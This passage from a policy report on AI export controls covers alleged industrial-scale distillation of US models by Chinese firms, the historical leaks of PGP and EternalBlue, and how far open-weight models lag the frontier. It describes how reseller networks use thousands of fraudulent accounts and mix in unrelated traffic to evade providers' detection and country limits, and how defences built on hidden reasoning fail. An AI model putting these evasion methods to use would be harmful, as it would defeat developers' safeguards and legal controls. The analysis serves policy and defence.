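Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, and says it has high confidence in the results. In Moonshot's case, some records matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation. But such a fast switch is good evidence that MiniMax valued answers from the newest model.

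In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

The government went further on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and says the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale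 Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies give no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

The advisory lists the models each company used, but some of the dates don't fit. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither can have helped with the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions.

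The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot could have had ordinary access to Fable 5 for at most about five weeks, because the June export order interrupted access and testers were already examining Kimi K3 in July. If the agencies are right, a rival can make use of a new model's answers within weeks. Even so, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious browser attack in those tests, possibly in part because of Fable 5's safeguards.

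### The Chinese position

In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. It said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

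Distillation is a legitimate technique, as the Chinese officials say and the US advisory agrees, and it isn't illegal in itself. The American complaint is mainly about how the companies got the models' answers and what they did with them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, and Anthropic says the accounts were fraudulent. AsiaOne reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't tell companies to distil American models.

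### How resellers get around country restrictions

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. People in China can still use it through resellers, which the US agencies call "transfer stations". A reseller opens or buys many accounts, some directly with the developer and others through cloud platforms. A customer sends the reseller a request, and the reseller's software forwards it through one of these accounts and returns the answer. Some resellers automatically remove information that could identify the customer. If the developer closes an account, the software switches to another.

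Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so the traffic looked more like normal use. When access is resold, the developer sees the reseller's account details and may never learn who sent the requests. If the law treats access as an export, the developer may be exporting to someone it cannot identify.

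Resold access often costs much less than the official price, partly because companies can share premium subscriptions, which charge a flat monthly fee for use up to a limit. Suppose, with invented prices, that a $200 monthly subscription allows as much use as $2,000 would buy through the API. A reseller that shares it among ten customers at $40 each takes in $400, and each customer gets $200 worth of use. The US agencies recommend watching for accounts whose use is out of proportion to what they pay, but those accounts may also belong to honest subscribers who use the service heavily.

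### Whether distillation closed the gap

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor, and warns against basing policy on the idea that Chinese progress comes only from theft.

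The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. The campaigns show that the companies thought the answers were worth having, but not how much their models improved. The amount of text doesn't settle this either. Developers train leading models on trillions of words, so a few billion tokens might be about a thousandth of the total. Yet a small set of good examples can have a large effect, as the experiments with S1 and LIMO suggest. A proper test would compare two models trained identically, except that one saw no answers from American models. Only the Chinese developers could run it at full scale, and they have little reason to publish the result.

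Toner's view seems the most reasonable given the public evidence. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude seem too few to explain its progress on their own, although it may have taken much more from other companies. MiniMax, with 13 million exchanges, appears to have relied on Claude far more.

A smaller effect would still matter for an export control. Suppose distillation shortens a rival's lead time from twelve months to eight. At 0.1 leaks a year, expected denial in the earlier calculation falls from 11.4 months to 7.7. Protecting the weights also becomes less valuable, because cutting the leak rate from 2 a year to 0.1 now adds 3.3 months of denial instead of 6.2. A government that pays for secure data centres but ignores distillation may therefore get about half the benefit it expected.

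The effect of distillation on chip controls is less clear. Anthropic argues that distillation makes the controls more important, because a company needs advanced chips to distil at scale. Reuters notes that it could also undercut them, since it lets Chinese developers draw on American capabilities and build smaller models that cost less to run. Both effects are real, but they apply at different stages. The teacher model's owner supplies the computing power that produces the answers, while the distiller still has to train the student model.

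The Shanghai researchers warned that Chinese developers who rely too much on distillation may, in the longer term, neglect original research and end up waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also expects the abilities of distilled models to be fragile as American companies get better at detecting distillation. This would limit how far a company can get by copying, but it could be years before American developers benefit.

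### Identity checks and limits on use

A developer could require a passport or company registration before it opens an account. Resellers would then have to borrow, buy or forge identities. At a hypothetical price of $200 each, 24,000 identities would cost $4.8 million. That is a small expense for a group of companies that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on training data, but the cost would be a greater obstacle to a criminal or a small reseller.

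If developers checked every customer's identity, ordinary users would have to hand over documents and trust the developer to keep them safe. Some would wait for approval, and people without the right papers might lose access. Anthropic has concentrated on tightening verification for the routes that fraudsters exploited most: educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. This spares most customers but adds paperwork for students, researchers and small companies, who often have the least time and money for it.

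Stricter limits on each account would not have stopped these campaigns either. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a programmer working with an AI agent could reach in an ordinary project. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, but it could have spread the work over more accounts. A limit low enough to prevent someone from collecting a set of 1,000 examples would make the model useless for many paying customers.

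### Detection and altered answers

Developers can look for patterns across accounts instead. One request to analyse data is not suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training material. Anthropic has built software to detect such patterns. It works best against large campaigns and poorly against a careful company that wants only a few thousand answers.

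Even accurate detection software can flag many honest customers, because so few accounts belong to distillers. In an invented example, a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. If its software flags 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 23,000 distillers and almost 100,000 honest customers. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, it will still flag about 10,000 honest customers. A developer would therefore be reluctant to close every suspicious account automatically.

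The US agencies recommend a less drastic response: altering the answers given to suspected distillers, without telling them, to make the answers less useful for training. According to SecureWorld, the changes could include shallower reasoning or a different but still correct way to reach the answer. The Next Web objects that every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers with no way to know. Distillers may well notice sooner than these customers because, according to the agencies, Chinese companies already test answers for such countermeasures.

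Developers can share what they find, so that a network blocked by one company doesn't move to another. They already share some of this, but Toner says their lawyers advise them to limit the sharing in case it breaks antitrust law. Toner wants the Justice Department to issue guidance that allows it. Sharing technical signs of fraud would do ordinary users little harm, but if companies also passed on wrong suspicions, one false alarm could cut a customer off from several models.

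### Hidden reasoning and penalties

Most leading developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning and the final answer, because the full reasoning is especially good training material. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding the full reasoning gives little protection once the copier trains its model further, and that withholding more would also harm ordinary users. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, as does anyone checking the model's work for mistakes.

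The essay in Just Security argues for penalties because technical defences have not deterred the campaigns. The government could freeze a company's assets, put it on a list of Chinese military companies, or require a licence for exports to it. These measures would hurt a company with foreign customers and investors more than one that sells mostly in China. They would also affect Americans who rely on the company's models, including small businesses that chose them because they were cheap.

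An essay in War on the Rocks opposes a general ban on distillation. It argues that a ban would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading companies at the expense of every other developer. These objections are much weaker against penalties for fraudulent accounts. Investigators can show that a company used false identities without proving what its model learned, and honest researchers could still use distillation.

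### Training data for sale

Chinese developers can also buy training material openly from American companies. Dagher cites reporting that the six biggest Chinese labs together spend over $500 million a year with US data companies. These vendors hire professionals to write demonstrations and build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise. A convincing copy of a workplace messaging program can cost around $300,000. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis wrote that training environments from one vendor, Surge, played a large part in improving models from Moonshot and Z.ai.

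This trade overlaps with distillation because vendors use leading AI models to generate data and to grade other models' attempts. One vendor, Mercor, spends more on this than on its own employees. A Chinese lab that buys such data may be getting an American model's outputs second-hand, without opening an account.

The Justice Department already restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but its rule excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual. Dagher wants the president to extend the rule to made-to-order training data. Vendors could not sell that data to listed Chinese developers, and would have to find out who owns every other customer and what the data is for. Public datasets would stay exempt.

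Identity checks are much more promising here than for a hosted model, because a vendor has a handful of well-known customers instead of millions. Ordinary AI users would hardly notice the checks. But the vendors would lose revenue, and Chinese labs would have a stronger reason to build up their own data industry, which Dagher describes as underdeveloped. Four American companies hold more than three-quarters of the market, so replacing them would probably take time.

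A ban on sales would not stop theft from the vendors. In early 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor. Toner thinks much of it is probably usable for training advanced models. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes the breach as a threat to the lead that American developers get from specialised data. Mercor supplied several of those developers, so one break-in could reveal what each had paid to teach its models.

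## Earlier leaks of controlled software: encryption and hacking tools

Governments tried to contain valuable software long before language models existed. Until 2000, the United States used export law to restrict strong encryption. It also keeps hacking tools secret, including some it buys from private companies. Both kinds of software have leaked. The encryption leak embarrassed the government, but the controls stayed in place for most of a decade afterward. One leaked hacking tool helped cause billions of dollars of damage within three months.

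### What the encryption controls were meant to deny

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, almost all its users were governments, so the State Department licensed it as a munition. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, advised on which exports to allow.

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that the export controls later restricted encryption within the United States as well. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of each product, so Americans also got the weaker encryption allowed for export. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and both he and Landau criticized the controls and worked for a computer maker, Sun Microsystems.

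The US government couldn't keep the mathematics of encryption from foreigners. In the 1970s, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law, but the talk went ahead, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The NSA had to settle for a voluntary scheme in which authors could ask its opinion before publishing. Export law still worked on finished products, because the companies that made them had something to lose by breaking it.

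The rules mostly limited the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries every key. In 1992, the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with the software company RSA to approve products quickly if their keys had no more than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. The same computer would have needed roughly 5,500 years for a 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's own standard.

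### How PGP got out

In 1991, the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. In a sworn declaration published by the digital-rights group EFF, Zimmermann says the release was prompted by a Senate proposal that called for secure communications equipment to include a way in for the government. Zimmermann wanted Americans to have encryption before it became illegal, according to the declaration. Copies soon reached the internet and other countries. Programmers abroad helped write the next version, which used a Swiss encryption method.

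Prosecutors in California investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996. Zimmermann maintained throughout that someone else put PGP on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government didn't challenge the book, although it claimed the power to control the same code in electronic form. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book helped end the investigation, but the prosecutors gave no reason. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned printed PGP code to make a version that nobody had exported electronically.

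From 1991, anyone abroad who was determined to get strong encryption could do so. But most people used the encryption built into their browser or office software, which American companies still had to weaken for export. The controls therefore preserved much of the NSA's access to ordinary communications for more than eight years after the leak. A software export control can fail to stop determined users and still slow adoption by everyone else. That might be enough for a government that wants to keep a technology out of a rival's whole economy, but not for one that fears its use by a few dangerous people.

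### What ended the encryption controls

The government faced pressure from foreign products as well as leaks. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reported 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. The count doesn't measure sales, and Americans for Computer Privacy, a group campaigning for looser rules, paid for part of the survey. A 1996 government study had found that American software still dominated world markets.

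Even so, some customers switched. The German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. The controls had cost American companies sales of banking software as well as encryption.

This gave American companies a strong reason to lobby. In September 1998, the government lifted its controls on most exports of encryption with keys of up to 56 bits. Two months earlier, researchers had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. By then, customers wanted 128-bit keys. In 1999, a bill to loosen the controls had passed five House committees and was heading for a vote when the administration announced that it would change the rules itself. Vice President Al Gore,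 who made the announcement, was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

From January 2000, key length was no longer a major factor in US controls on encryption exports, and companies could export most retail encryption products after a single review. European governments removed controls on exports to one another and to close partners that June, and the United States followed in July.

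The courts added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish encryption code online without a licence. He won in a district court and then an appeals court, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never happened, because the new rules let the government argue that the dispute was over. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says the debates that followed these suits settled that governments can control intangible code. That claim is reasonable for code that a company keeps secret but too strong for published code, because the Supreme Court never ruled on the question and the *Junger* decision in 2000 gave source code free-speech protection.

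Writers disagree about which pressure did most to change the law. The Internet Hall of Fame credits leakage. It says the law changed once it was obvious that "software couldn't be contained like rocket motors". Zimmermann calls the outcome a triumph of activism and says the investigation made PGP more popular. Diffie and Landau give most weight to the internet, which created demand for encryption and made software harder to control. They also credit freely shared source code, the lawsuits, and the government's wish to buy secure commercial products.

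The timing fits Diffie and Landau's explanation better than the leakage account. The main restrictions stayed in place for years after PGP spread abroad, but the administration relaxed them within months once Congress was close to acting. Even without PGP, American companies would have wanted to sell secure products abroad and would have faced foreign competition. Leakage probably mattered most because it made the rules look futile.

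The government still reviewed products before sale, required reports on exports, and could require licences for sales to foreign governments and militaries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

### EternalBlue

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner didn't allow. The NSA reportedly had one called EternalBlue for more than five years. It used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and could take over another computer without its user clicking on anything. The NSA relied on secrecy to keep EternalBlue from everyone else, including Microsoft, which would have fixed the flaw.

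In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The public still doesn't know who they were or how they got the tools. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and on 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

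On 12 May, other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The US government blamed North Korea.

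NotPetya followed on 27 June. It started with a corrupted update to a Ukrainian accounting program and spread to companies around the world, including the shipping company Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion and blamed the Russian military. EternalBlue didn't cause all of that damage, because NotPetya also stole passwords and used them to reach computers that already had Microsoft's fix.

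The fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did. Many organisations hadn't installed it, and Microsoft hadn't at first offered it to the general public for some old versions of Windows. Even without the leak, skilled attackers could have found the flaw by comparing Windows before and after the fix, but they would have had to develop a reliable exploit themselves.

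The damage would probably have been worse if the NSA had not noticed the theft or had kept quiet about it. Nobody can patch a stolen AI model, but a developer that learns of the theft early could help software companies fix the flaws a thief is likely to find with the model.

The NSA may have lost control of some of its tools before the Shadow Brokers appeared. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools in March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. When a spy agency uses a hacking tool, it exposes the tool to its targets, much as an AI developer that sells a model's answers gives distillers something to learn from.

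### An executive who sold exploits to Russia

Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. In April 2022, he contacted Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Over three years, he sold the broker eight of Trenchant's tools under contracts worth up to $4 million, and collected about $1.3 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) puts the company's loss at $35 million.

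Trenchant kept the tools on a network with no connection to the internet, the same basic defence that the SL5 draft proposes for the most sensitive AI models. Williams had full access to the network and could carry the files out on a phone or portable drive. The FBI warned Trenchant in October 2024, two and a half years after the first contact. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams, by then general manager, oversaw the company's investigation, and that Trenchant dismissed one of his subordinates. Williams sold another tool in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts.

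The SL5 draft's rule that no one may enter protected areas alone might have made the copying harder, but only if it also applied to the head of the company. An AI developer would similarly need someone outside the chain of command to investigate its most senior staff.

Export law played little part in Williams's punishment. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and received 87 months in prison, far longer than Ding's sentence for stealing from Google. His lawyer argued that Trenchant could have sold the tools to any customer without government permission. The lawyer was seeking a shorter sentence and so wasn't neutral, and the guilty plea left the claim untested.

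In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, three men who had worked on hacking operations for a company in the United Arab Emirates agreed to the filing of charges that included conspiring to violate arms-export law. That law can reach people who sell their skills to a foreign government, and protecting files can't prevent that kind of leak.

The US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero on the day of Williams's sentencing. They were the first under a law against the theft of American trade secrets, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026).

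### From government customers to criminals

Williams kept selling even after he learned that a broker in South Korea was offering some of the same code. Another case shows how widely resale can spread such tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces an iPhone hacking kit of the same name, containing 23 exploits, through three groups during 2025. A customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it in February. By summer, suspected Russian spies were using it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year criminals in China were using it to steal cryptocurrency.

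Google doesn't know how the kit passed from one group to the next. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, but that doesn't show that Williams sold it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose securing AI models against terrorists while accepting that a superpower could probably steal them. The case of the Coruna hacking kit suggests that keeping models from terrorists is hard to separate from keeping them from states, because tools made for governments can reach criminals within a year. A state might guard a stolen AI model more carefully than a hacking kit, since the model would be worth more, but it would have to protect the model from its own contractors and corrupt officials.

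Coruna had already lost some of its value with age. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had fixed all the flaws the kit exploited by the time Google saw it in use, though iPhones with older software were still vulnerable. The suspected Russian group later adopted a newer kit, DarkSword. Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) reports that a version of DarkSword leaked onto the internet a week after researchers identified the kit, and that more attackers began to use it.

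### How far the comparison with AI models holds

The three kinds of software differ in ways that affect both how easily they leak and how much a leak matters.

| | Encryption program | Exploit | Weights of a leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| To recreate it | A skilled programmer and published research | Expert work, which AI models can increasingly do | Enormous spending on chips, data and staff |
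| To use it | An ordinary computer | An ordinary computer | Advanced chips, and many of them for large-scale use |
| What makes it less useful | Very little, if the method is sound | A fix, once people install it | Better models, though it keeps its old abilities |

PGP is a poor comparison for a closed-weight model. Its source code fitted in a book, and other programmers could write something similar from published research. Printing a model with a trillion weights at 750 to a page would take more than a billion pages, and nobody could recreate the model from a description without paying to train it. PGP is a better comparison for algorithmic insights and for open-weight models, which the January 2025 rule left out.

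Foreign competition and commercial pressure carry over more easily to AI. American AI companies want foreign customers, and Chinese developers offer alternatives, as Brokat did. Under the old munitions rules, officials could forbid an export even if the buyer would get the product elsewhere. Under the Export Control Reform Act, they must now consider foreign development of the technology, a control's effect on American development, and whether the control would work. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that many controls on AI software would be ineffective by these standards, and that this is why agencies had imposed so few.

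EternalBlue is closer to what governments fear from a stolen AI model, because a few people could do great harm with it at little cost. But an exploit loses some of its value with each fix to the software it attacks. Operation Zero promised Williams extra money for updates that would get around new fixes, so it still depended on someone with Trenchant's skills. A thief with a model that finds software flaws could use it to write those updates or entirely new exploits, and so would depend less on such experts.

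### The cases that nobody hears about

PGP and EternalBlue are famous because they got out. They show that software can escape a powerful government's control, with very different consequences, but not how often this happens. If the NSA had 500 secret exploits and lost 20, the public would hear only about the 20. Even EternalBlue reportedly stayed secret for more than five years. At 2 leaks a year, the higher rate in the earlier calculation, the chance of it staying secret for five years would be about one in 22,000.

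Some controls have lasted much longer. Diffie and Landau judge that the encryption controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years, though for much of that time few private customers wanted encryption. Western governments have restricted exports of high-performance jet engines since the Cold War, and these controls are a stronger example because other countries badly wanted the engines. China has built jet fighters since the 1950s but still used Russian engines in its most advanced ones in the late 2010s. Having an engine to copy wasn't enough, because much of the skill lies in making and testing parts that can survive extreme heat. Training a leading AI model also takes skills that are hard to copy, but a country that steals the finished weights needs far fewer of those skills because the model already works.

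## How fast capabilities spread and what misuse followed

No stolen copy of a leading AI model has surfaced in public, so nobody can observe directly what people would do with one. Open-weight models are the nearest substitute because their users can run them in private and remove the safeguards, as a thief could with stolen weights.

Open-weight models are a reasonable guide to what happens when a fairly capable model reaches everyone, but a poor guide to what an intelligence service could do with the best model. A stolen model might be the best in the world, while a published one is usually months behind. Defenders can use a published model too, and cloud companies compete to host it, whereas a thief might share a stolen model with nobody. A developer that plans to publish can also leave dangerous material out of the training data.

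### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of general ability. On this index, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the leading model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by finding the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

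This method is lenient toward open-weight models. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the model's best-estimate score to be higher raised the average lag to six months. The gap in points implies a similar lag. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the gap is about seven months of progress.

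Measurements may understate how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. Developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on the public tests but eight to ten on the private ones. Leading developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so Epoch AI can't score them.

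CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a lag of about eight months when it tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It gave each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and the difference between them determines the model's chance of answering correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a question that DeepSeek V4 Pro would get right half the time, GPT-5.5 would be right about 93% of the time.

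DeepSeek's model looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were private. On one private test, in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%. On a mathematics test, the scores were 100% and 97%.

For misuse, the lag in hacking ability matters more than the average lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks and the longer one from simulated networks, where AISI has less data. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's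 GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index.

| What the measurement compares | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models, five subjects, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and the best closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
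| Chinese and US models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The last row also comes from Epoch AI, which found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023.

Some observers think the lag has almost disappeared. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. But the difference is small in mathematics and large in programming, so a percentage gap doesn't translate directly into months of lag.

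Kimi K3 revived the argument in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of tests on building websites and apps. The policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in hacking tests published a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for the older GLM-5.2.

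In the earlier calculation, cutting the leak rate from 2 a year to 0.1 adds one month of denial if the rival is four months behind, 2.7 months if it is seven months behind, and 7.8 months if it is fourteen months behind. A rival with no leaks at all might need longer than the measured lags, so they don't exactly match the lead times in that calculation. The lags already include whatever rivals gained from distillation or undiscovered theft, and they start when a model goes on sale, which may be months after its developer finished it.

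### Why falling costs help followers and leaders

Rivals can also catch up without any leak, because it keeps getting cheaper to train a model to a given standard. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate this into two steps:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computing, f_h is the number of operations it buys, and f_a is the performance a developer can get from those operations. Better chips increase f_h, and better methods increase f_a. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

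When training gets cheaper, more developers can reach a given level of capability (the access effect), and every developer can get further on the same budget (the performance effect). The leading developer therefore loses its monopoly on last year's capabilities while moving ahead to new ones.

As a rough illustration, suppose better methods halve the computing needed to train a given model every eight months, as they did for language models between 2012 and 2023. Pilz and colleagues report that computing power per dollar doubled about every two years. Together, these trends would cut the model's training cost to a quarter each year. A model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $250 million a year later and about $1 million after five years. A developer that spent another $1 billion after the first year would get a model that would have cost $4 billion a year earlier.

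On these figures, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would stay about 20 months behind if both used equally good methods. The measured lags are much shorter. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek used about a seventh of the computing power. Eight months of average progress in methods would cut the computing power needed by only half. DeepSeek may have had unusually good methods. Distillation could also have helped, as The Decoder sees signs of it in Kimi K3's results. Epoch AI also labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, so the true difference in computing power may be smaller.

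The access effect matters most for misuse, because a dangerous model stays dangerous after better ones appear. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first at the developers with the most computing power and then to spread. Perfect security can therefore delay misuse but probably can't prevent it for good. Publishing the weights removes the delay, because recipients don't have to pay for training.

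### What a recipient can do with limited computing power

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, so a user would need about 40 of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold them in memory. Compressing each weight to half a byte would reduce the number of chips to about ten, with some loss of quality. Few criminals own such hardware, but they can rent it or pay a company that hosts the model.

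Hosted open-weight models are cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten thousand attempts a day with GLM-5.2 would cost about $168 million a year. China could afford that, but US export controls might keep it from getting enough chips, while a ransomware gang would need very few chips.

Chinese developers were short of computing power in 2026. In January, Justin Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of the team's computing power. Lin gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. The same month, Z.ai limited new subscriptions to its coding service because it lacked capacity. Even with a stolen American model, these companies would still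 have had to divide their computing power between serving customers and doing research.

Chinese developers have also trained models with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10^25 operations to train V4 Pro, a tenth of the January 2025 rule's threshold. An American rule with that threshold would not have covered this model, though it was no more than eight months behind the frontier.

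The hardware barrier also falls with time. In August 2025, models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models of no more than a year before, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Someone who wants a particular ability may therefore only have to wait until a model that has it can run on a home computer.

### Military use

The best-known military case involves Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT from an early version of Llama with 13 billion weights. They trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission, but it had no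 practical way to stop them.

Llama probably made little difference. The researchers described ChatBIT in June 2024, when better Chinese models were already available for download. On Epoch AI's index, the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 scores 105, compared with 112 for a similarly sized Qwen model and 117 for the larger Yi-34B, both released in late 2023. The researchers saved some effort by using a familiar model, but they could have started from a Chinese one. The public reports also didn't establish that soldiers ever used ChatBIT.

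Since then, the Chinese military has turned to domestic models. In October 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said could use DeepSeek's technology to run support missions autonomously. Tenders and product launches are evidence of demand, but they don't prove that the systems work in the field.

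American export controls can't stop the Chinese military from using a Chinese model whose weights it already has, but they could still deny it a better American one. How much that matters depends on the task. Summarising documents doesn't require the best model in the world, but finding new software flaws might.

### Cyberattacks with open-weight models

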